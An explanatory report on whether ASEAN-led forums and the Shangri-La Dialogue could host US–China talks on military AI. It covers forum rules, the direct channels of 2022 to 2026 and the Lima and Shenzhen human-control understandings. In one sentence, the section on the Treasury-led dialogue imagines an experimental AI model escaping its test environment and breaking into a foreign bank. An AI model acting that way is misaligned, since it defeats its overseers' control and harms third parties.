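# ASEAN-centred security forums as venues for US–China talks on military AI

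## The forums, their members and their rules

American and Chinese officials attend several of the same security meetings in Southeast Asia each year. The main ones are the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting-Plus (ADMM-Plus) and, for national leaders, the East Asia Summit. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc of eleven states, leads the ADMM-Plus and the East Asia Summit, while a London think tank runs the Shangri-La Dialogue. If direct talks on military AI break down, can a regional meeting host them instead? The two militaries are talking directly in late 2026, but China cut several direct military channels in 2022 and could do so again.

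Military AI includes every use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to target selection, autonomous weapons and advice to commanders. Most of these uses need no diplomacy, and talks between the United States and China would concern the smaller set that could start or widen a conflict neither government wanted.

### Risks that talks would address

The simplest danger is machine error. In March 2003 the software of a US Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as a hostile missile. The crew fired and killed both airmen. The Patriot ran on older, rule-based software, but a system that has learned from data can make the same kind of mistake, and engineers may find it harder to trace. Software can also misread intentions. An AI tool that sifts satellite images and radio traffic might mistake a large Chinese exercise near Taiwan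 for the start of an invasion. If American forces moved in response, that would look to Beijing like preparation for an attack.

Speed makes such errors harder to catch. A destroyer's captain who sees an unidentified aircraft approaching would normally hail it by radio and wait for an answer. If the ship's software recommends a shot within seconds, and the captain believes the other side's software is just as quick, the captain will be strongly tempted to skip the radio call.

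Uncrewed craft make close encounters harder to manage because nobody aboard can answer a radio or judge a near miss. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up a US Navy underwater glider off the Philippines and kept it for five days. That glider was slow and unarmed, but with an armed drone that steers itself, both governments would have to guess whether a person had ordered its last manoeuvre.

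The gravest risk is in nuclear command. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight after its satellites picked up sunlight on high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. An AI system that filtered such warnings or drafted response options could leave officers less room to doubt an alarm.

Governments can reduce these risks without a treaty. They can warn each other of tests, keep a hotline open or agree what a drone should do when a crewed ship comes near. Diplomats call such voluntary steps confidence-building measures, and ASEAN's forums have worked on them for three decades.

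### Five forums compared

| Forum | First met | Organiser | Members | Who attends | Frequency | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Regional Forum | 1994 | ASEAN chair | 27 participants, including the United States and China | Foreign ministers | Annual | Chairman's and ministerial statements |
| Shangri-La Dialogue | 2002 | International Institute for Strategic Studies | No fixed membership; 44 countries in 2026 | Defence ministers, military chiefs, scholars | Annual | Speeches and sideline meetings |
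| East Asia Summit | 2005 | ASEAN chair | 11 ASEAN states and 8 partners; United States and Russia since 2011 | Heads of state and government | Annual | Leaders' declarations and statements |
| ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) | 2006 | ASEAN chair | 11 ASEAN states | Defence ministers | Annual, with a separate retreat | Joint declarations |
| ADMM-Plus | 2010 | ASEAN chair | 11 ASEAN states and 8 partners | Defence ministers | Annual since 2017 | Joint declarations and statements, exercises |

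The ASEAN Regional Forum is the oldest of these bodies and has the widest membership, with North Korea, Pakistan and the European Union among its participants. Foreign ministries run it. According to ASEAN's official statement on the 2005 meeting, foreign ministers held the main session, and defence and military officials met separately the day before. New ideas move slowly up to the ministers. *ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF)*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), describes a preparatory group that considers new work plans and confidence-building measures about a month before senior officials meet. The senior officials then endorse the year's activities and consider any statements proposed for the ministers.

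ASEAN's defence ministers started their own meeting, the ADMM, in 2006. Neither the United States nor China belongs to it. The ADMM's online library lists ten joint declarations and statements between February 2018 and March 2024, on subjects from terrorism to recovery from Covid-19. In 2010 the ministers added the ADMM-Plus, which includes eight partners, the "Plus countries": Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The ASEAN chairman's statement from its first session describes it as the first official defence forum to bring ASEAN's ministers together with those of key outside powers. The US defence secretary, Robert Gates, and his Chinese counterpart, Liang Guanglie, signed its founding declaration in Hanoi that year.

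The ministers at first planned to wait three years before meeting again. They have met annually since 2017, according to the ADMM's *About the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting Plus* (2026), and seven experts' working groups run exercises and seminars between meetings. The groups cover maritime security, counter-terrorism, disaster relief, peacekeeping, military medicine, mine clearance and cyber security, but none is devoted to AI.

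The East Asia Summit has the same eight partners as the ADMM-Plus but gathers heads of state and government, so defence officials have no seat. When an American president has stayed away, the summit's list of past meetings shows a vice president, a secretary of state or a national security adviser in the president's place. Premier Wen Jiabao, who signed for China in 2005, headed the government but did not command the armed forces. The summit can still produce common texts on difficult subjects. Lee Brago (2026) reported in *ASEAN leaders, 8 dialogue partners commit to UNCLOS* that leaders meeting in Manila on 17 November 2026 adopted a joint declaration of commitment to international law. The declaration singles out the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States has never ratified.

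### The Shangri-La Dialogue is not an ASEAN meeting

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, started the Shangri-La Dialogue in 2002 and still organises it. The Dialogue does not meet under ASEAN auspices, though commentators often say it does. In *Shangri-La Dialogue 2014*, IISS explains that the region's defence ministers had no forum of their own when the Dialogue began, and reports that attendance grew from about 160 delegates in 2002 to 364 in 2013. The 2026 edition drew 54 ministerial-level delegates, according to *Singapore To Host 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026), a notice from Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF).

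The annexes to the ASEAN Charter (ASEAN, 2007), updated in January 2026, list the ADMM and the ASEAN Regional Forum among the bloc's ministerial bodies. A second annex lists outside organisations associated with ASEAN and is broad enough to include the ASEAN Chess Confederation and the ASEAN Kite Council. Neither annex lists the Shangri-La Dialogue or the IISS.

Although the dialogue is not an ASEAN forum, it is easily mistaken for one because it takes place in an ASEAN capital with funding from that government, and ASEAN's defence ministers use the weekend for their own business. MINDEF's *ASEAN Defence Ministers Emphasise Importance of Free and Open Flows Amidst Disruption* reports that the ministers discussed ADMM-Plus exercises and reaffirmed ASEAN's central role in the region at an ASEAN breakfast during the 2026 dialogue.

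The IISS sets the programme of the Shangri-La Dialogue and chooses whom to invite, so no ASEAN government can veto a panel on autonomous weapons. *The Shangri-La dialogues*, an article in The Strategist by a journalist who had reported on 16 of the first 20, notes that the meeting requires neither consensus nor a final communiqué, and that ministers disagree loudly and in public. As a result, ministers leave Singapore without a shared text or a body to carry out what they discussed.

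### Consensus, non-interference and centrality

Article 20 of the *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) makes consultation and consensus the basic principle of ASEAN's decisions. In practice, a text passes only if no member objects. Where consensus fails, the ASEAN Summit, the meeting of the bloc's own leaders, may decide how the decision is made. The summit has no authority over the United States or China, however, and both accepted consensus as a guiding principle when they signed the 2010 ADMM-Plus declaration. An ADMM-Plus joint statement therefore needs the agreement of nineteen governments, and either power can block any sentence about its own weapons.

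The forums usually produce texts that require little of their members. In its joint statement of November 2025, the ADMM-Plus (2025) committed its members to practical cooperation through "flexible, voluntary, nonbinding and resource-efficient contributions". A voluntary text on military AI cannot make the United States or China disclose how a targeting system works, but it is easy for both to sign, which may be necessary for a first agreement between rivals.

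The Charter also protects ASEAN members from interference in their internal affairs, and the ADMM-Plus declaration extends this principle to cooperation with the partners. No ASEAN forum has inspectors, and a government that does not want to discuss its AI programmes can call them a domestic matter and cite the forum's own principles.

"ASEAN centrality" is the least precise of the three ideas. The Charter makes ASEAN the "primary driving force" in the regional arrangements that it starts, and the defence ministers say ASEAN is to be "in the driver's seat". Centrality lets ASEAN decide who may join. The founding declaration of the East Asia Summit (2005) leaves the criteria for participation to ASEAN, and a country can enter the ADMM-Plus only if all ASEAN members agree. Centrality also lets ASEAN members see new proposals before the partners consider them together, under procedures collected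 in the ADMM's *2021 Concept Paper on the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting's External Engagements*.

Suppose the United States wanted the ADMM-Plus to adopt a scheme for announcing trials of uncrewed vessels. American officials would first give the proposal to their "country coordinator", the ASEAN member that currently handles the bloc's relations with the United States. The coordinator would pass it to the ADMM chair for the agenda of a working group of ASEAN defence officials. The coordinator's job is to convey the proposal, but it may also state its own view, even if it opposes the proposal. After the working group, the proposal would go to ASEAN's senior defence officials and then to the ministers. Officials from all nineteen countries, including China's, would take it up in the formal process only after ASEAN's members had considered it.

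One reluctant ASEAN government can thus stop an American or Chinese proposal before the other power has to respond to it. But a proposal that gets through under ASEAN's name may be easier for Beijing or Washington to accept than one that comes from the other.

The 2021 rules also limit the ADMM to six informal sessions a year with individual Plus countries. These sessions must have no official record and lead to no follow-on work. The limits do not apply to sideline meetings, which are private bilateral talks between governments attending a larger event, so the American and Chinese ministers can hold one without anyone else's consensus.

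### What the chair controls

The ASEAN chairmanship rotates each calendar year in alphabetical order of the member countries' English names. The same country chairs the East Asia Summit, the ADMM, the ADMM-Plus and the ASEAN Regional Forum, which gives it unusual influence across all four. The Philippines held the post in 2026. Singapore took over the defence ministers' meetings on 29 October, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026). Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) reported that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. handed over the wider ASEAN chairmanship for 2027 on 17 November.

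The chair influences the agenda mostly because it receives proposals from outside and consults the other members about them. A chair that cares about military AI can give the subject time and find supporters for it, while an indifferent one can leave it until the next country takes the chair. Neither can force the subject on a member that refuses.

The chair may invite special guests to ADMM and ADMM-Plus events, but only from among ASEAN's existing partners and approved observers. These guests may attend ceremonies, meals and similar occasions, but not the official meetings. A chair could not, for example, invite an AI company's chief scientist to join the ministers' meeting as a special guest.

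Drafting probably matters more. The host's officials normally write the first draft of a joint text and choose which compromises to propose to the delegations. If those fail, the host, as chair, can issue a chairman's statement in its own name. The statement can mention a subject on which the participants could not agree on wording, but it binds them even less than a joint declaration, and a government can disown any paragraph it dislikes.

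The Charter also requires the chair to ensure a timely response to emergencies affecting ASEAN, including by offering its "good offices" (diplomatic help in bringing two parties together). A collision between American and Chinese drones in the South China Sea could qualify. The chair could then offer a place to meet and carry messages, if both governments accepted the help.

### Four tests for a venue

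A meeting that both countries attend does not automatically become a channel between them. Four tests help to tell the two apart.

A venue for talks on military AI must first bring officials who can speak for the armed forces and change what they do, such as a defence minister, a senior commander or the official who writes policy on autonomous weapons. Even two defence ministers may have quite different authority. China's minister does not command troops, because that power lies with the Central Military Commission under the Communist Party leader. The most senior official China sent to the ADMM-Plus in 2026 was an embassy attaché, who can deliver a message but can hardly negotiate.

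Those officials also need to talk in private. Neither side will describe how its systems fail, or where it would keep a human in charge, in front of seventeen other delegations and the press, so a plenary session of prepared speeches is unsuitable, however senior the speakers. A sideline meeting offers enough privacy, and an unofficial dialogue can too. In these dialogues, scholars and former officials, sometimes joined by serving officials in a private capacity, try out ideas that their governments can later disown.

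The third test is whether both governments have accepted the same text. It can be short and non-binding, because officials can still cite the agreed wording at the next meeting. Matching speeches do not meet this test, and a chairman's statement counts for less than a joint statement because neither government has to endorse the chairman's wording.

Last, a venue must support work between meetings. Military AI is technical, and ministers cannot settle in half an hour what counts as an autonomous weapon or which tests warrant a warning. Officials need a mandate and a scheduled next session to work through such questions. The ADMM-Plus has senior officials and working groups for this purpose. The Shangri-La Dialogue has a smaller "Sherpa" meeting in the months before it, where delegates exchange views but do not negotiate for their governments. The 2026 Sherpa meeting drew about 85 delegates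 from 33 countries, regional groupings and international organisations, according to MINDEF's *Chan Chun Sing*.

How much each test matters depends on the problem. After a collision at sea, if phone calls went unanswered, a private meeting between the right two people would be very valuable even if they wrote nothing down. A lasting rule on how armed drones operate near crewed ships would require an agreed text and follow-up work as well as such a meeting.

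## Direct US–China talks on military AI, 2022 to 2026

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, China refused the Pentagon's immediate request for a call between the two defence ministers. Episodes like this are the main argument for using regional forums. If Beijing withdraws military contact whenever relations sour, a subject as sensitive as military AI needs a venue that neither government can close. The record since 2022 only partly supports this argument. China cut several channels, but they later reopened, and in November 2026 the two militaries held two rounds of talks within three weeks. Neither government's account of those talks mentions AI, which presidents and economic officials have handled instead.

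### The military channels

The oldest regular channel is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the two defence ministers signed in 1998. Under it, officers discuss recent close encounters between ships and aircraft and review how both sides have followed the rules of behaviour they adopted in 2014. They meet on a schedule, often months after the events they discuss, so the MMCA is of little use while an incident is under way.

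The Defence Policy Coordination Talks have the widest agenda. A civilian from the Pentagon's policy office and a Chinese general discuss the whole defence relationship, including Taiwan and the coming year's visits. Calls between theatre commanders are closer to operations. The PLA divides China into five theatre commands, and the eastern and southern commanders control the forces that face Taiwan and the South China Sea. The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group discusses how each side can reach the other quickly, and through whom.

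| Channel | Who takes part | Main subject | After August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMCA meetings | Officers from the US command in the Pacific and from the PLA | Safety at sea and in the air | China cancelled them; they resumed in April 2024 |
| Defence Policy Coordination Talks | A Pentagon deputy assistant secretary and a PLA major general | The defence relationship as a whole | China cancelled them; they resumed in January 2024 |
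| Theatre commanders' calls | The head of the US command in the Pacific and a PLA theatre commander | Operations in the region | China cancelled them; commanders spoke in September 2024 |
| Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group | A Pentagon director for China and a PLA senior colonel | Ways to communicate in a crisis | China's announcement did not name it; it held its fourth meeting in November 2026 |

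These descriptions don't exclude AI. MMCA officers could discuss a near miss between a drone and a destroyer under their existing mandate, and the policy talks could cover almost anything. The limits on detail are tighter. A 1999 US law bars the Pentagon from contacts that would expose the PLA to advanced US capabilities in a dozen areas, including surveillance and nuclear operations. An American officer could therefore propose how far an armed drone should stay from a crewed ship, but could hardly explain how the drone's software recognises such a ship. The PLA is at least as secretive about its own systems.

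### How China cut the channels, and how they came back

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. On 5 August China's foreign ministry responded with eight measures. It cancelled the theatre commanders' talks, the policy talks and the MMCA meetings, and suspended cooperation in five civilian areas, including climate change and drug control. The two defence ministers still met in Cambodia that November, on the sidelines of the ADMM-Plus.

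Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025) describes two encounters between US and Chinese forces during the months without regular talks. In May 2023, by the American account, a Chinese fighter crossed in front of a US surveillance plane over the South China Sea. Days later, a Chinese warship cut across the path of an American destroyer. Beijing blamed the United States for sending its forces so close to China. Officers would normally have discussed such disputes at MMCA meetings, but none were being held.

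When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023, they agreed to restore the high-level military contact that China had cut off in August 2022. Policy officials met in Washington in January 2024, and officers met in Hawaii in April under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. A Chinese theatre commander did not speak with his American counterpart until September 2024.

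The recovery then slowed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Al Jazeera cites an assessment by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that military communications had been "limited" since then. That November the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said after a sideline meeting in Malaysia that the two countries had agreed to set up new military channels.

### Geneva, May 2024

At the California summit, the two sides also promised to hold government talks on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, which included several civilian ministries and agencies. Neither side presented the meeting as a defence negotiation.

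At the talks, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about US restrictions on their access to technology, chiefly advanced chips, and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI rules. Washington had said beforehand that its technology controls were not negotiable. The two governments issued separate accounts afterwards, with no joint text or date for a second round. In August, when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing, the two sides spoke of holding a second round at a suitable time, but it had not taken place when Biden left office.

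US export controls on chips were probably the largest obstacle. Talks on AI safety that excluded the controls left out the part of American AI policy that hurt China most, but if the United States had agreed to include them, a discussion of risk would have become a negotiation over concessions. This problem was harder to avoid because neither delegation was led by someone who could offer a military measure unrelated to chips, such as advance warning of a drone test.

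### Lima, November 2024

After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House said both leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). They also called for prudence in developing military AI. China's official summary repeated the point about nuclear weapons.

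GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms before Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 not to give AI control over nuclear weapons. It notes that Beijing had until then declined to make a public declaration. The United States gave up little, since Biden had signed a memorandum a month earlier that forbade the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that Sullivan acknowledged the agreement's modest aim, telling reporters that neither country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons and that human control of the decision was "a good place to start".

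The Lima statement reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for people but does not cover the information on which they decide. Either country could let an AI system filter satellite warnings like the one Petrov received in 1983, or rank the options shown to a president, without violating it. American policy already went further, because the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. The agreed text is the best result that direct talks on military AI have produced, but the Lima meeting gave no officials the job of building on it and created no group to define terms or check compliance.

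### The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

Trump paid a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years. Shortly before the visit, Wang (2026) warned in *Could military AI use be on the agenda* that the two sides might struggle to agree on military AI. The two sides discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

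Chinese and American scholars gave the summit more credit. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argued that it had moved AI questions onto more pragmatic ground. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published at Stanford, saw the start of "institution-building efforts" on the two countries' mutual vulnerabilities as a little-noticed achievement. The September summit partly supported that view.

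On 20 September, four days before Xi met Trump in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*. China's official news agency said only that the two had discussed issues relating to AI. On the morning of the summit, Trump lowered expectations, saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and adding that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

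The outcome was nonetheless more concrete than anything on AI since Geneva. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China published its own list, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives in full. The seventh item contains the same two commitments in nearly the same words, but uses the term "AI". Both governments promised a further exchange in November or earlier.

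The last commitment on China's list, separate from the one on AI, is that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but reported analysts' view that its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

The incident channel still had no stated procedure. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what notice each side would give. Two months later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A hotline can work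 with simple rules, but both governments need to know who is responsible for answering it.

### Shenzhen: a spoken agreement

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the interview at length.

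This would be a much larger commitment than Lima's, since it covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. How much larger depends on which of Bessent's statements is taken as the agreement. The first covers "any" military decision. Bessent then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. An air-defence battery that fires at a single aircraft, as the Patriot did in 2003, is covered by the first statement but probably not by the other two. "Involved" is also vague. It could describe an officer who chooses the target, one who has ten seconds to cancel the machine's choice, or one who switched the system on that morning.

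China's written account is compatible with what Bessent described but does not confirm it. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xi made the statement alone, put it as something the countries should do, and did not refer to military decisions. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would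 work.

On the same day, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three countries reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI or repeat the sentence from Lima, although two of the three governments had already accepted it. The planned dialogue might still take up AI in nuclear command, but Russia's participation would mean it was no longer a bilateral channel.

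Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often agree on a principle in private and leave the wording to officials. But an American negotiator who wanted to hold China to the Shenzhen understanding could cite only an American's summary of it, whereas the Lima sentence is in China's own published record.

Even a written version could have little effect if the two sides defined its terms differently. According to Breaking Defense, an American defence news site, China defines an "autonomous weapon" narrowly, as a system that operates without any human oversight and that nobody can shut off. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a government could renounce autonomous weapons under this definition and still build almost every system it planned. In 2023, a UN committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. The United States voted in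 favour, while China, which disagreed with the resolution's definitions among other things, abstained. Officials from the two countries would have to agree on what "human involvement" meant before their militaries could apply it to a ship or a drone.

### The military talks of November 2026

Officials who could do that work met before and after the summit. At the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group in Washington on 2 and 3 November, Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, who helps to run the PLA's relations with the Americas and Oceania. They discussed additional channels for managing crises and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). According to the Chinese defence ministry's account in Xinhua's *Chinese military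 confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), they also discussed carrying out what the presidents had agreed and avoiding miscalculation. Neither government mentioned AI or the crisis memorandum that the militaries had promised in September to conclude quickly.

The MMCA meeting in Shanghai opened on 18 November, the day before Trump met Xi, and closed the day after. The agenda, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), covered the current situation at sea and in the air, the year's record under the encounter rules, and measures to improve safety. The officers had held a similar session in Hawaii in May. The published accounts of the two sessions do not mention AI. The two sides agreed on topics for the 2027 working group, but the Chinese navy's release did not list them.

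AI probably had no agenda item of its own at either meeting. Governments usually announce a new subject when they want credit for it, and in November both governments wanted to show that relations were improving. But short public accounts are weak evidence of what people said, and AI may still have come up. An officer who spoke about drones in Shanghai would in effect have been speaking about AI, and the Washington group discussed the presidents' September agreements, which included the AI incident channel.

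Senior contacts were growing too. Global Times reported that General Yang Zhibin, who commands the PLA's Eastern Theatre, led a delegation to a conference of defence chiefs in Canada in 2026, and that the delegation met bilaterally with the Americans there. In mid-November a journalist asked China's defence ministry about reports that the US defence secretary and the American commander in the Pacific might soon visit. The ministry confirmed only that the two sides were coordinating on dialogues at different levels.

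### A dialogue led by the Treasury

The AI dialogue runs on a different track from all of these meetings. Bessent proposed the incident channel, explained its purpose and announced the Shenzhen understanding. His counterpart, He Lifeng, is responsible for trade talks. In September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

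Its planned subjects are mostly civilian. According to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings and keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. These aims come close to military questions, but finance ministers and trade negotiators do not set the rules for weapons such as missile batteries.

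This arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He meet often and have their leaders' confidence, and both governments have strong reasons to keep the trade talks going. The economic relationship the two men manage already includes chips, which were a major reason the Geneva talks failed. An AI dialogue within that relationship may survive quarrels over Taiwan that would end a purely military one. In 2022, China cut defence talks within days of Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, while trade between the two countries continued. But if the tariff truce collapses, the AI dialogue could end too.

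Defence officials have several channels to each other but no public instruction to use any of them for AI. In some cases the choice of channel would be clear. If an experimental AI model escaped its test environment and broke into a foreign bank, the Treasury's incident channel would be the obvious place to report it. If a drone boat rammed a destroyer, the theatre commanders would want to talk. But if a Chinese analysis tool wrongly concluded that an American exercise was cover for an attack, PLA officers might discover the error only after they had moved missiles. They would have good reason to explain themselves quickly, but it is unclear whether they should use the Treasury's channel, which may have no military staff, or a defence channel that has never publicly dealt with software.

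The presidents could easily close this gap by telling the crisis working group to add AI to its next agenda, or by having a defence official sit in on the Treasury's dialogue. They agreed at Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which could include either step. Until someone gives that instruction, no defence officials are known to be responsible for carrying out the agreement that Bessent described.

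### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The longest sustained conversation about military AI has taken place outside government. In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security. Its first leaders were John Allen, a retired Marine general who then headed Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Scholars, former officials and retired officers took part and could discuss which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack, or how a navy might signal that a vessel had no crew.

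The dialogue continued through the freeze of 2022 and 2023. In 2024 the two institutions published a glossary of AI terms that experts from both countries had worked through together, so that American and Chinese officials who used the same word would at least know whether they meant the same thing. The official talks have lacked this kind of work, which takes longer than a one-day meeting like the one in Geneva allows.

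The influence of unofficial dialogue on policy is hard to measure. Both scholars and officials were arguing for human control over nuclear launch well before the presidents met in Lima, so similar wording does not show where the presidents got the idea. Participants also know little about current classified systems, or are not free to discuss what they know. An unofficial group can draft language for a government that wants an agreement, but it cannot pass on a warning during a crisis, because neither military would give a professor's assurance the weight of an order from the other side's commander.

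### Fragile, but recoverable

Those who distrust the direct channels can point to China's repeated suspensions of them. China suspended military exchanges in 2010 over arms sales to Taiwan, and cut them again in 2022. In July 2024, with most defence contacts restored, it halted newly begun talks on arms control and non-proliferation, again over arms sales to Taiwan. Several disputes could cause another rupture. At Shenzhen, Xi warned the United States to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) pointed to new American curbs on AI chips, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington. Personal ties between commanders offer little protection against a rupture. General Charles Brown and General Liu Zhenli held the first high-level military call after the California summit, in December 2023. Trump dismissed Brown in February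 2025, and China announced an investigation of Liu in January 2026.

Each of the defence channels China cancelled in 2022 later resumed. The MMCA has lasted through the collision of an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001, several Taiwan crises and five American presidents. The two countries' leaders have also been in direct contact. During the September visit, Xi said "Our two militaries should maintain regular dialogue", according to The News International's *Xi urges US-China military dialogue and warns against confrontation* (2026). Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by the end of November and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. No regional forum offers talks at that level nearly as often.

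The argument that talks recover is stronger for slow work than for crisis management. A gap of 17 to 25 months does limited harm to work such as agreeing on a shared definition of human involvement, which officials can pause and resume. It is disastrous for crisis management, because the channels tend to close over the same disputes that make an accident likely and dangerous. China refused the balloon call within hours of the shootdown, when the conversation would have been most useful. It also declined a ministers' meeting in Singapore that June, and the two countries' defence ministers held no substantive talks until a video call in April 2024.

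## The Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore

The Shangri-La Dialogue is the one weekend of the year when the American defence secretary and senior Chinese officers are usually in the same hotel. Neither government has to invite the other or explain the trip, because both delegations attend the conference anyway. The two countries' defence ministers held private talks there in 2022 and 2024, but China declined a meeting in June 2023. China's minister has not attended since 2024, and in 2026 a military professor gave the Chinese view of AI in war.

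### How the weekend works

A president or prime minister opens the Dialogue with a speech on Friday evening. Defence ministers speak in plenary sessions on Saturday and Sunday, often three to a panel, and take questions from the floor. In 2024 the US defence secretary spoke alone in the first plenary on Saturday, and his Chinese counterpart spoke alone in the first plenary on Sunday. That year's Dialogue had 581 delegates, about 300 journalists, seven plenaries and six special sessions (IISS, 2024).

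The special sessions are smaller. A few officials make opening remarks on a subject such as Myanmar or cyber defence, and the delegates at the table discuss them. The IISS streamed all six sessions live in 2024, so they are not private.

Questions from the floor can be hostile, and governments also use them to challenge each other. After Lloyd Austin, then US defence secretary, spoke in 2024, a senior colonel from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences asked whether Washington was planning a NATO-like alliance in Asia. The next day China's defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, faced questions from a Washington Post columnist about Taiwan and from an IISS trustee, who asked how anyone could trust China when "your words and your actions are totally opposite". Defence ministers from one-party states rarely have to answer such questions in public at home.

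The more useful conversations happen in private, such as at the lunches Singapore's defence minister hosts for his visiting counterparts. The first in 2026 drew 31 ministers and their representatives, according to de Souza (2026). MINDEF's *Mr Chan* reports that ten attended the second, where they discussed cyber risks, undersea cables and innovation in emerging technologies. Ministers can speak more freely at a lunch than on a stage, but less freely in front of thirty colleagues than in a smaller group.

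Delegations can hold confidential talks in the hotel's meeting rooms. The IISS arranged 91 bilateral meetings in 2024 and believes that many more took place independently. Mothership (2025) reported that ministers joked to their Singaporean host about how hard they had to work, with so many meetings in one day. *Global tensions set to stalk Singapore's flagship defence summit* (Kok and Torode, 2026) lists intelligence chiefs and weapons makers among the regular guests. In 2023 Reuters revealed that senior intelligence officials from about two dozen countries, including the United States and China, had met secretly in Singapore during the dialogue weekend, so two delegations can evidently keep a conversation quiet there.

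### Who pays and who sets the agenda

The Singapore government supports the event, and companies pay for much of the rest. The lead sponsors in 2024 were the arms manufacturers Airbus, BAE Systems, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab. The next tier included Google, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, an American company whose software helps armed forces analyse intelligence and choose targets. Anduril, which makes autonomous drones, paid for a smaller package. Palantir sponsored the Dialogue again in 2025, and Helsing, a German military AI company, did so in 2026, according to Mothership's *No more 'freeloading', China's delegation, war in an AI age* (2026).

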